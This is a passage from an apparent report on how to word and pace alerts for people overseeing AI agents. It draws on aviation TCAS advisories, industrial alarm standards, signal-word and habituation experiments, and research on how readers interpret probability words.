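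> (100 ÷ 550) × (500 ÷ 6,441) × 0.1 = 0.00141

The first two fractions compare the dimensions of a near-collision, in feet, with the average vertical and horizontal distances in the 15 events. The last factor is an earlier estimate that one near-collision in ten is an actual collision. Multiplying the two results gives 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, or about one every 15 years in Europe. The tolerable rate for a catastrophe caused by equipment was one per billion hours. The calculation is rough because it infers the chance of a near-collision from average distances in a small sample, but the result was far enough above the tolerable rate to justify a change.

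### Testing "Level off, level off"

The proposed solution replaced the four TCAS advisories with one, "Level off, level off", which told the pilot to stop climbing or descending. The green area on the display no longer gave a misleading cue, and the words now stated the required action. Because the phrase, the display and the manoeuvre changed together, later improvements can't be credited to the wording alone.

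The first tests were computer simulations of aircraft encounters, which measured the collision risk with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. In a scenario meant to represent current operations, the figure was 22.0% for the existing version, 20.8% after a separate correction, and 20.5% once the level-off advisory was added. The simulated pilots could be slow, aggressive or unresponsive, but they never went the wrong way. The small gain therefore came from the new manoeuvre, and the simulation could not measure the benefit of clearer wording.

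Two sets of simulator sessions did involve people. In May 2006, 14 airline pilots and 12 air traffic controllers worked through three scenarios based on real events, without knowing what the study was about. Both groups found the new advisory acceptable. That November, 19 pilots from seven airlines flew from Paris to Frankfurt and back in a more realistic simulator. They received up to seven advisories, and the experimenters switched between the old and new versions of TCAS during cruise.

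Eighteen of the 19 pilots preferred "Level off" to the old phrase, "Adjust vertical speed", and one had no preference. Their behaviour is stronger evidence for the change than their opinions. They responded to "Level off" about as quickly and firmly as to "Climb" or "Descend", but their responses to "Adjust vertical speed" were slower and weaker than expected. One pilot, a native English speaker, went the wrong way after hearing the old phrase until a colleague intervened.

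The sessions were too small to show that the new phrase had solved the problem. Nineteen pilots each responded to up to seven advisories, which gives at most 133 responses. Even if all 133 advisories had been "Level off" and no pilot had gone the wrong way, the true error rate could still have been about 2%. The project that devised the change also produced the evaluation. The results were a good reason to adopt the phrase, but only data from real flights could show whether wrong-way responses had become rare.

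### What pilots did with the new phrase

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It assesses pilots' responses to 759 initial "Level off" advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. It scores each response in two ways, and the results differ greatly.

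| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 324 (43%) | 476 (63%) |
| Too weak | 83 (11%) | 214 (28%) |
| No response | not a separate category | 31 (4%) |
| Opposite | 315 (42%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Excessive | 37 (5%) | 37 (5%) |

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS required. An aircraft that is still climbing counts as "opposite", even if the pilot is already slowing the climb. The average vertical speed when the advisory began was more than 2,100 feet per minute, so many pilots needed longer than eight seconds to level off. Method B allows five seconds for the pilot to react and accounts for how fast the aircraft can safely change vertical speed. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot made the climb or descent steeper. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends Method B for monitoring.

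Method B better measures whether pilots misunderstood the phrase, and by that measure only one pilot in 759 went the wrong way. The airline figures for the old phrase imply that roughly 3% to 5% of responses were wrong, which would have meant at least 20 errors in a sample this size. The comparison is loose because the two sets of figures come from different aircraft, instruments and definitions, but a difference this large is still good evidence that the redesign reduced wrong-way responses.

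The collision-avoidance instruction "Level off" did not eliminate wrong responses. EUROCONTROL's *Level Off RA not followed* (2022) describes a crew who heard it and descended faster, reaching 2,700 feet per minute. They didn't realise their mistake until investigators told them. The two aircraft passed 1,035 feet apart vertically, and would have been 1,293 feet apart if the crew had levelled off.

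A clear phrase also doesn't guarantee a full response. By Method B, pilots properly followed only 44 of 148 "Climb" advisories, or 30%. They responded too weakly to 41% and did not respond at all to 24%. "Climb, climb" is about as plain as an instruction gets, so better wording is unlikely to help much with the remaining failures. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons for them.

The most useful lesson for an agent's escalation flag is to name the action rather than the thing to be changed. For the invoice that exceeds its purchase order, "Adjust amount on 4471" could mean paying less or raising the order to match the invoice, and an operator in a hurry will choose whichever they do most often. "Pay only the order amount" has one meaning. However, TCAS can name an action because its designers know which manoeuvre separates two aircraft. A monitor often can't determine the right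 response to an agent's problem, so a confident instruction could be worse than a clear description of the choice.

### Rules for what an alarm should say

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plant operators to review their control rooms. NRC reviewers now use the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), which had its third revision in 2020. The guidelines cover the physical and functional features of the displays and controls people use to run a plant.

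NUREG-0700 calls for alarm text that uses standard terms and describes the condition specifically. An alarm should identify its source and state any action the operator must take immediately. If the operator has to verify the problem before acting, the alarm should also give the measured value and the limit. If one alarm covers several possible faults, the operator needs a way to find out which one triggered it.

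A generic alert from an agent monitor fails most of these points:

> Policy violation detected. Review agent activity.

> The invoice agent tried to pay £12,400 without a second approver. The limit for one approver is £10,000, so the payment is blocked. You can assign a second approver or reject the payment.

The second alert gives the source, the value, the limit and the available actions. It also shows that the payment is blocked, so the operator knows nothing will happen while they decide.

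NUREG-0700 combines research with older design standards and specialists' judgement. Research on how people read displays broadly supports its advice on legible, specific text, but its individual guidelines were not necessarily tested in a control room, and none were tested on messages that a language model writes afresh each time. A designer can apply them to the template around such a message by reserving fixed fields for the source, the value and the limit, and filling those fields from records rather than from the model's description.

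### Rules for what counts as an alarm, and how many are too many

Process industries such as refining and chemicals use three closely related documents. EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain, first appeared in 1999 and reached its fourth edition in 2024. ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, first appeared in 2009 and had a new edition in 2016. IEC 62682, the international standard, is based largely on ISA-18.2 and reached its second edition in 2022.

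ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define an alarm as a signal to the operator of an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Many messages don't meet this definition because they require no action or the action could wait until next week. These belong in a log or report. Before adding an alarm, engineers record its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available, in a process called rationalisation.

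By this definition, "212 of 214 invoices reconciled" should never interrupt anyone. An approval request for a payment due at 16:00 qualifies, but "Unusual activity detected" does so only if its designer can say what the operator should do about it. Designers can rationalise types of alert, such as a payment to a new account or a deletion that can't be undone, even though they can't rationalise every fault an agent might have.

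The documents also give numerical targets, which show how far Milford Haven was from a manageable load. The last row compares these targets with the earlier example of a monitor that raises 209 alerts a day, assuming one operator receives them all in an eight-hour shift.

| Measure | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the first 10 minutes of a major upset | Fewer than 10 is manageable, more than 100 is excessive (EEMUA 191) | Milford Haven: about 250 per 10 minutes |
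| Share of alarms at each priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high (all three) | Milford Haven: 87% high |
| Average alarms per hour for one operator | About 6 is acceptable, about 12 is the most that is manageable (ISA-18.2, IEC 62682) | Agent monitor: 26 |

The monitor raises more than twice the maximum number of alerts per hour. If its false alarm rate were 0.1% and its hit rate stayed the same, it would raise 19 alerts a shift, or two to three an hour, which is well within the target.

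These numbers rest mainly on experience and expert judgement. After Milford Haven, HSE commissioned a survey of alarm systems in British plants. Bransby and Jenkinson published it in 1998, and it informed the first edition of EEMUA 191. A survey like this can show what alarm loads operators face and which ones they find tolerable, but an experiment that varied the alarm rate would be better suited to showing whether performance drops at a particular rate. The priority shares are also a rule of thumb, meant to keep the top category small, and no one has shown that 5% is better than 3% or 8%.

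A limit for plant alarms may also be too high for agent alerts. A plant operator who recognises an alarm may already know the response, whereas an operator overseeing an agent may have to read a log first. At two minutes per alert, 12 alerts an hour would take 24 minutes. Designers can use the industrial figures as a first warning that a load is too high, but should set their own limit by measuring how long their operators need to check an alert properly.

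### Warning, caution and advisory in the cockpit

Unlike the process standards, US aviation law defines the alert categories. The regulation 14 CFR 25.1322, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote in 2010, sorts alerts on large aircraft by how soon the crew must notice and respond.

| Category | Awareness | Response | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red |
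| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Needed | May be needed later | Any except red or green |

The categories depend on urgency rather than on the size of the possible loss. An agent's plan to email a customer list to an outside address in ten seconds would call for a warning. A £48,200 payment to a new bank account might call for only a caution if the bank won't process it until tomorrow. Many software products label messages by severity alone, which leaves the operator to work out how long they have to act.

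The regulation also requires alerts to be understandable when several occur at once, and to disappear when the condition ends. Warnings and cautions must get attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Designers must prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts and limit the use of red, amber and yellow for purposes other than alerting, so that the colours keep their meaning. A coding tool that shows routine error text in red breaks this rule about colour.

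The FAA's advisory circular on the regulation recommends that a message name the general system first, then the specific part or location, and then the problem. A crew can see from the first word which system is affected. An agent monitor could follow the same order with "Payments: Northgate Paper: bank account changed today".

The cockpit rules have more experimental support than the process industry's alarm limits. Around 1980, Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas studied alerting schemes for the FAA, partly in simulators, and the results informed later design guidance. But pilots learn the alert categories in training and see them in every aircraft, while an office worker who supervises agents from three suppliers may see "warning" used in three different ways. A designer who borrows the cockpit terms therefore can't assume that operators will know the definitions. Laboratory research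 on signal words shows how untrained readers interpret them.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Under the Article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

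These duties apply only to systems the Act treats as high-risk, which include certain regulated products, safety components of those products, and systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that filters job applications would normally fall under Article 14, but one that only matches invoices to purchase orders probably would not.

The Act originally applied Article 14 to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

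Article 14 has no rules on the wording of alerts. It doesn't define categories such as warning and caution, limit how many alerts an operator receives, or specify what an approval request must contain. An approval request that reads only "Allow this action?" would be hard to reconcile with the duty to let people interpret the agent's output correctly, but the Article sets no test for whether a message is clear enough.

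## Laboratory experiments on severity words and repeated warnings

Most warnings open with a signal word, such as DANGER or CAUTION, that indicates how serious the hazard is. Experiments with untrained readers show how much people agree on the severity each word conveys. Like most operators of AI agents, these readers know the words only from everyday English. Other laboratory studies have tested alerts that include the likelihood that they are true, and have followed people who see similar warnings day after day.

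### How people rank signal words

The American standard for safety signs and labels, ANSI Z535, and the international ISO standards share three colour-coded words for hazards to people, according to In Compliance's *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels*. Atlas Copco's *Safety signal words*, a page from an equipment maker's manual, gives definitions of this kind and adds a fourth word for other matters:

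| Signal word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| DANGER | Will result in death or serious injury if not avoided |
| WARNING | Could result in death or serious injury if not avoided |
| CAUTION | Could result in minor or moderate injury if not avoided |
| NOTICE | Not related to personal injury |

DANGER differs from WARNING only in the likelihood of injury ("will" rather than "could"), and WARNING differs from CAUTION only in the severity of the injury. Readers could not work out these differences from the words alone. The definitions also fit AI agents badly, because a fraudulent payment of £48,200 injures nobody and so would count only as a NOTICE.

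Hellier, Wright and Edworthy (2000) point out in *Investigating the perceived hazard of warning signal words* that standards often recommend DANGER, WARNING and CAUTION, in descending order of severity. In *Hazards associated with three signal words and four colours on warning signs*, Chapanis (1994) tested whether people perceive the same order, using signs with white, yellow, orange and red backgrounds. They generally did, and they agreed most about DANGER, especially on red. A small but statistically significant number of judgements about WARNING and CAUTION conflicted, and there was little agreement about which colours suited those two words.

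In *Connotation of hazard for signal words and their associated panels* (Young, 1998), participants built signs on a computer for 30 scenarios of varying danger, choosing the word they thought fitted each hazard. Their choices did not match the hazard levels in most standards. Colours and symbols conveyed the level of hazard better than some other parts of the sign.

The broad ranking holds across different groups of readers. In one pair of experiments, 298 schoolchildren, 70 undergraduates, 98 older people and 135 non-native English speakers rated how careful 43 possible signal words would make them, and the groups ranked the words in a consistent order. *Chinese perceptions of implied hazard for signal words* compared ratings of 16 Chinese words by 120 people in mainland China with American ratings and found similar results. But neighbouring words in a ranking can differ little in strength.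 Polič, Zabukovec and colleagues found in *Moč in učinkovitost opozorilnih besed* that the Slovenian word for "caution" had an average strength of 3.47 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 2.98 for "direction".

People also notice more than severity in signal words. When researchers asked people how similar 17 signal words were, the answers reflected three dimensions: the level of hazard, how explicitly the word implied a risk, and how explicitly it gave an instruction.

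For agent alerts, a designer can reasonably expect operators to see DANGER as more serious than CAUTION. Expecting them to separate WARNING from CAUTION is riskier, although cockpit rules rely on exactly that pair. Where the difference is one of urgency, a deadline is clearer than either word:

> Decide by 16:00, when the bank sends the payment.

An important limit of these studies is that participants rated words or made signs with nothing at stake, whereas an operator sees the same word many times and finds out what follows it. If nearly every WARNING is about a freight surcharge, that experience will probably influence how the operator interprets the word more than its dictionary meaning does.

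### What a stronger word adds to the same facts

*Printed Warning Statements and Signal Words on Intended Carefulness* tested different signal words in warnings that also stated a hazard and an instruction. People said they would be more careful when a warning had a signal word than when it had none, and more careful with DEADLY than with DANGER.

The facts in the message were the same each time, so the stronger word raised people's concern without giving them any more evidence. That may be acceptable on a bottle of poison, where the danger is certain, but on an alert from a monitor that is usually wrong, it encourages operators to read too much into the alert. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which is easier to change than what they do. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviews two studies of behaviour. In one, most participants continued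 using an online bank despite increasingly alarming security warnings. In the other, people responded poorly to every version of a browser's warning about an insecure connection, with no significant difference between versions.

Guidelines usually ask for a message that names the hazard, the consequence and the action. The signal-word experiment compared opening words, not specific and general messages, so it can't show how much each part contributes. Kim and Wogalter (2015), in *Effects of emphasis terminology in warning instructions on compliance intent and understandability*, note that researchers have paid little attention to the instruction in a warning. The cockpit alert's change from "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off" is better evidence for naming the action because pilots had to respond to the alert, but the display and the manoeuvre changed at the same time.

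The earlier alert about £48,200 going to a new bank account already gives the operator something to check. Adding DANGER might speed up the response, but only if the word appears rarely enough that operators still take it seriously.

### Alarms graded by likelihood

An alarm can also indicate how much evidence supports it. In 1988 the psychologists Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which have several levels, each with a different chance of being true. They tested them on only four people, who responded to alarms while keeping a moving cursor on target. The likelihood alarms improved people's responses to the alarms when the tracking was difficult, but did not affect their tracking.

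*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports a larger test with 44 master's students. As in Manzey's first experiment, the students ordered supplies and decided whether to repair flagged containers they couldn't check. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and 68 triggered an alert. One group saw the same message for all 68 alerts, another saw the alerts divided into two levels, and the third saw them divided into three.

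| Levels of alert | Message: the molecular weight is... | Alerts | Share true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | too high | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two | potentially too high | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Two | too high | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three | potentially too high | 34 | 18% | 1 |
| Three | probably too high | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Three | too high | 16 | 88% | 16 |

Students with graded alerts answered every alert at the top level. At the lowest level, those with two levels answered 12 of 52 alerts, and those with three levels answered 1 of 34. We can use these counts to estimate how many faulty and sound containers the students would have repaired, because nothing within a level helped them tell true alerts from false ones. The estimates are about 16 faulty and 22 sound containers with one level of alert, 17 and 11 with two levels, and 20 and 9 with three. The measured results follow the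 same pattern. Grading significantly reduced needless repairs, and three levels produced fewer wrong decisions overall than two. However, grading didn't significantly reduce how many faulty containers students missed, which is usually the more serious error.

Besides its wording, each level had its own colour, and before the main task the students practised on 100 containers and learned how often each level was right. The experiment therefore can't show how people would interpret "potentially" and "probably" without that preparation.

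Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that students with three alert levels had treated the lowest as an all-clear. If so, a single alarm with a higher threshold might work as well. Their laboratory later tested this with 59 participants by adding an alarm that sounded only for cases in the top two levels. About 69% of its alerts were true, and participants using it responded to nearly all of them. They missed fewer faults than any other group, even though the alarm itself missed more. Three alert levels were still better than one low-threshold alarm for separating faulty containers from sound ones, but two levels were not significantly better.

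This supports the earlier calculation that an operator may stop more dangerous actions with a monitor that raises fewer alerts. The monitor in that example raises 209 alerts a day, 9 of them true. A higher threshold picks out 16 of those alerts, 6 of them true. If the monitor graded its alerts by labelling these 16 "probable" and the other 193 "possible", only 3 of the 193 (1.6%) would be true. The students ignored nearly every alert at a level that was right 18% of the time, so a designer should expect operators to ignore the "possible" alerts too. The monitor might as well log those 193 alerts for someone to sample or search later.

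Graded alerts can also save time when people can check an alert before acting. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, participants with a single level of alert checked 92% of alerts before acting. Those with two levels also checked 92% of the weaker alerts, but they checked only 37% of the stronger ones and made repairs directly for most of the strong alerts they did not check. Both groups made equally few mistakes, but the group with graded alerts completed more supply orders. An operator who has to read long logs to check an alert could save more time than these participants did, but would act on some strong alerts that are false.

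### When grading did not help

Wickens and Colcombe also compared graded alerts with a plain alarm in their two cockpit experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The graded version used red or a spoken "conflict, conflict" for likely conflicts between aircraft, and amber or "traffic, traffic" for borderline cases. Grading gave no general benefit. In the first experiment, pilots' tracking error was about 7% higher with graded alerts, and in the second, pilots using them detected conflicts less accurately when the tracking was hard. Colcombe reached a similar conclusion in a dissertation covering four experiments, where grading did not offset the harm that a lower alert threshold did to the pilots' other work.

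The amber alert may have given the pilots too little information. In both experiments, about half of the amber alerts were true, but slightly more than half of all the aircraft were real conflicts. Seeing amber therefore gave a pilot no better idea of the chance of a conflict, but the pilot still had to interrupt the tracking to deal with the alert. In the container experiment, by contrast, the chance of a fault was 30% before an alert and 50% after a "probably too high" alert.

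A middle level for agent alerts needs the same test. Before adding "possible policy breach" between "policy breach" and no alert, a designer should confirm that the actions it would flag are dangerous much more often than the agent's actions in general. The level is also only worth having if operators should respond to it differently than to the other two, for instance by checking the action rather than blocking it.

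### How attention to a repeated warning fades

Habituation can set in quickly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people clicked through the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

Such experiments show people many warnings in one sitting. To study a longer period, Vance and colleagues showed people security warnings on five consecutive working days and recorded their responses with a brain scanner and an eye tracker. The brain reacts less strongly to an image it has already processed, an effect called repetition suppression, and the eyes stop on fewer points of a familiar image. Both measures detect fading attention without relying on self-reports.

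Attention to the warnings fell over the week and only partly recovered overnight. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, a 2017 conference paper on five-day habituation, concluded that single-session experiments are a valid substitute for longer ones, because the same pattern held across the working week.

The researchers also tested polymorphic warnings, which look different each time they appear. They had earlier compared 12 kinds of variation and found that four held attention best: a symbol such as an exclamation mark, a red background, a jiggle, and a zoom that enlarged the warning as it appeared. People habituated substantially less to warnings that varied in these ways, and the advantage lasted all five days.

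Brain activity is only an indirect measure of behaviour, so the group ran a second experiment, lasting three weeks, in which people saw warnings about privacy permissions as they installed apps on their own mobile devices. Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings* reports that by the end, nearly 80% of those who saw varied warnings were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design every time. Of the habituation studies here, this one most resembles an operator's work, because people saw the warnings over several weeks while doing another task.

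The variations were visual, however, and two of them, red and movement, would cause problems on an operator's screen. If red appears merely for novelty, it can no longer mark the alerts that need an immediate response, which is why cockpit rules restrict its use. Movement draws the eye to an alert whether or not it is important, and an operator with 20 agents on one screen would see alerts moving all day. Both are easier to justify for a small group of serious alerts, such as those for irreversible deletions.

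Putting the facts of the case first would also make each alert look different without using another colour. There is some reason to expect this to work, because the theory behind the experiments is that people compare each new warning with their memory of earlier ones and pay more attention when the two don't match. But these studies varied symbols, colour and movement, so they don't show that changing a supplier name or amount is enough to draw attention.

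Another option is to make the response less automatic. Vance and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons appeared in a random order. For an operator with dozens of harmless requests to approve, moving the buttons would slow each approval and could cause wrong clicks.

### Alarm loads and trained crews

At least one experiment has tested the alarm-rate limits in industrial guidelines. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes a study in which students performed almost equally well at every rate from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, although EEMUA's earlier guidelines had called ten very likely unacceptable. At 20 alarms in ten minutes, performance fell significantly, but it was about 40% better when the display grouped alarms by priority. This suggests that grouping matters most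 when many alarms are waiting. The study doesn't justify ten alarms every ten minutes all day, because students in a short session can probably sustain a pace that would wear down someone on an eight-hour shift.

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000) reports a more realistic study with professional operators. Six two-person crews handled disturbances in a full simulated control room in Halden, Norway, which reproduced a plant they already knew. Each crew completed 16 trials, with one simpler and one more complex disturbance for each of eight alarm designs.

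The designs differed in three ways. Alarms appeared on tiles in fixed positions, on a smaller set of tiles plus a list of messages, or within diagrams of the plant. Software filtered out no alarms, only nuisance alarms (about half of the total), or both nuisance and redundant alarms (about three-quarters). The alarms it filtered out either went to a separate low-priority list that stayed in view or were hidden until an operator asked for them.

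The choice of alarm design made little difference to performance. Every crew detected the disturbances and dealt with them effectively. The researchers considered and rejected the possibility that a flaw in the test had hidden larger effects. They concluded that all the designs were reasonably good and that crews compensated for the designs' weaknesses by looking elsewhere for information. The study can't show that alarm design is unimportant, because it deliberately included no bad design and, with only six crews, could easily have missed a modest effect.

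The 12 operators did have clear preferences. Eight ranked the mix of tiles and messages first. Ten preferred the heaviest filtering, and all 12 ranked no filtering last. Operators could recognise a tile by its position, often without reading it, which made tiles faster when many alarms arrived at once. Message lists were better for working out what had started a disturbance and how it had developed, because they gave times, values and the order of events. But lists took a long time to read, and most operators stopped scrolling through them when busy. Operators also liked a blinking asterisk beside each new message. At their own plant the whole message blinked, and they sometimes missed it in a quick glance.

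A designer of agent alerts can copy this division of labour. A few serious conditions, such as "Payment blocked" or "Agent stopped", could each have a fixed place on the screen, with a fuller message one click away. Operators would need time to learn the positions, and the approach only works for conditions that designers can name in advance. Operators would still have to read the description a monitor writes of an unfamiliar problem.

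The crews' views on filtered alarms are also relevant to the 193 "possible" alerts in the earlier example. Ten of the 12 operators preferred to have low-value alarms hidden but available on request. They found little of use in the low-priority list and worried that it might distract someone or that someone in a hurry might read the wrong list. But they didn't want those alarms deleted, because after a reactor shutdown they used them to confirm that equipment had responded as expected. One operator wanted maximum filtering only if its logic was completely correct. No one can guarantee that for an agent monitor, so its operators need a way to see what it has hidden.

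## Experiments on words and numbers for confidence

"Confidence" on an operator's screen can mean at least three things: the chance that the agent did the task correctly, the chance that an action is harmful, or the chance that the monitor is right. An operator who confuses them can make the wrong decision even when the figure is accurate.

### Three meanings of one phrase

Suppose this line appears beside the payment to Northgate Paper:

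> £48,200 to Northgate Paper, new bank account: 90% confidence.

The operator would lean towards approving if the 90% is the chance that the agent matched the invoice correctly, but should block the payment if it is the chance that the money is going to a fraudster. The 90% might also be how often the monitor is right about whether an account is new, although few new accounts are fraudulent. Or it might be the monitor's hit rate, the share of dangerous actions it catches. The monitor in the earlier example has a hit rate of 90%, yet only 4.3% of its alerts are true.

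Replacing the number with words doesn't help, because "high confidence" has the same three readings. A designer can remove the ambiguity by naming the event. All three of these hypothetical lines could be true of the same payment:

| What the figure covers | Clearer wording |
|---|---|
| The task | About 95 in 100 invoice matches like this one are correct. |
| The harm | About 30 in 100 payments like this one are going to the wrong account. |
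| The monitor | The monitor identified new accounts correctly in 99 of its last 100 checks. |

None of these is the operator's own confidence in the agent's result, which can be high when there is little reason for it.

### How people translate probability words into numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked what odds they meant. Sherman Kent, one of those responsible for the estimate, had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the board members who had agreed on the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

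Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but decided that their evidence couldn't justify such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five steps:

| Phrase | Chance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
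| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

A scale like this works poorly for alerts about rare dangers. An alert that is right 4.3% of the time would read "almost certainly not dangerous", and most operators would reasonably close it, although checking can be worthwhile if the loss would be large. Kent noticed the problem in intelligence estimates and reminded readers that when analysts call an event unlikely, they still mean it has about a one in four chance.

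Later research confirmed that people disagree about what these words mean. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, each with 11 to 683 participants, in which people gave percentages for probability words. The averages for 35 expressions were spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%.

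Estimates vary widely around these averages, both between people and between studies. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. In one of these studies, people's estimates for "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, gives a range of 17% to 89% for "possible", with an average of 42%.

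However, each person tends to interpret probability words fairly consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who always takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who always takes it to mean at least 75%. A single operator might therefore learn what one monitor's words mean. Wording alerts for a team is harder, because one member may pass an alert to another who interprets it differently.

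### Putting the number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a table defining its probability words. "Very likely", for instance, means a chance above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Of those who saw only the words, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%. Among those who could reopen the IPCC's table at any time, only 6% did.

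People interpreted the extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely". Some of the error with negative terms may come from the sentences, since three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative. Other participants saw a numerical range beside each term, and Budescu and colleagues recommended this format. Budescu, Por and colleagues later found the same shift towards the middle across 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*).

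A larger experiment compared more ways of showing the numbers. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight sentences from American intelligence reports, which follow an official scale for probability words. Each person saw the sentences in one of four formats and estimated the range of probabilities the writers meant.

| Format | Average overlap with the intended range | Best estimates inside the range |
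|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of meanings | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Overlap is the part the two ranges share, divided by the whole span they cover. If a reader answers 1% to 15% and the intended range is 5% to 20%, the shared part is 10 points and the span is 19, so the overlap is 53%.

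The link and the pop-up did little good mainly because people didn't use them. Fewer than half opened either one even once, although the pop-up group had instructions. Screens that hide the basis of a confidence rating behind a click may have the same problem. Microsoft's invoice agent, for example, puts its short reason behind an icon. Operators may open such an explanation more often than survey volunteers would, because their decisions have consequences, but busy operators also have less time.

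Readers also disagreed more about negative words. Their best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that a positive phrase draws attention to reasons the event might happen, while a negative phrase draws attention to reasons it might not. An alert is usually meant to make someone consider that something has gone wrong, which favours "possible wrong account" over "account unlikely to be correct".

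If a designer adopts an official scale without printing it, operators will still disagree about what "likely" means, because they can't know which scale the designer chose. "Likely" covers roughly 63% to 87% on Kent's scale, anything above 66% on the climate panel's, and 55% to 80% on the newer American intelligence scale.

### Why a severe outcome sounds more likely

The same word can suggest different probabilities depending on what might happen. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

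One explanation is politeness. People often soften bad news, so a doctor who thinks deafness is probable may say only that it is possible. Listeners know this and adjust the estimate upwards. With a milder condition, they see less reason for the doctor to be tactful, so they interpret the word more literally. Listeners may also lean towards a higher estimate because underestimating a severe risk would have worse consequences for them.

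Rarity has the opposite effect. When an event is common, people read a probability word as meaning a higher chance than when the event is rare. The two effects can work against each other on an oversight screen, where the worst events are usually also the rarest:

> Possible duplicate invoice.

> Possible leak of customer data.

Both alerts might have a 20% chance of being true. An operator could judge the leak more likely because it is worse, or less likely because it has never happened at the company. A designer can't predict which effect will be stronger. The polite-speaker explanation doesn't properly apply either, since a monitor has no feelings to protect. Printing "20%" in both alerts at least gives operators the same starting point, and they can then weigh the severity separately.

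### How people respond to a model's hedges

Language models can express doubt with hedges, which are phrases such as "I think" or "it's most likely". Researchers have tested whether people rely less on an answer that contains a hedge, including Kim and colleagues (2024), whose title quotes the first-person hedge "I'm not sure, but...", and Xu and colleagues (2025), who studied levels of verbal uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies as evidence that people adjust their reliance to how confident a model appears, and that reliable hedges can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

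Trust is a poor goal on its own. In Xu's experiment, trust was higher at a medium level of expressed uncertainty, but higher trust helps an operator only if the answers deserve it. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) named the underlying problem in their title, *What large language models know and what people think they know*. Readers can see only the words, so fluent wording may make them more confident in an answer that is no more likely to be right.

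First-person hedges are also ambiguous on a screen that combines several sources. "I'm not sure about this payment" could come from the agent that prepared the payment or from the monitor that checked it. "The agent found no matching delivery note" identifies the agent and gives the operator something to look up.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured reliance directly. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all bilingual in English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves.

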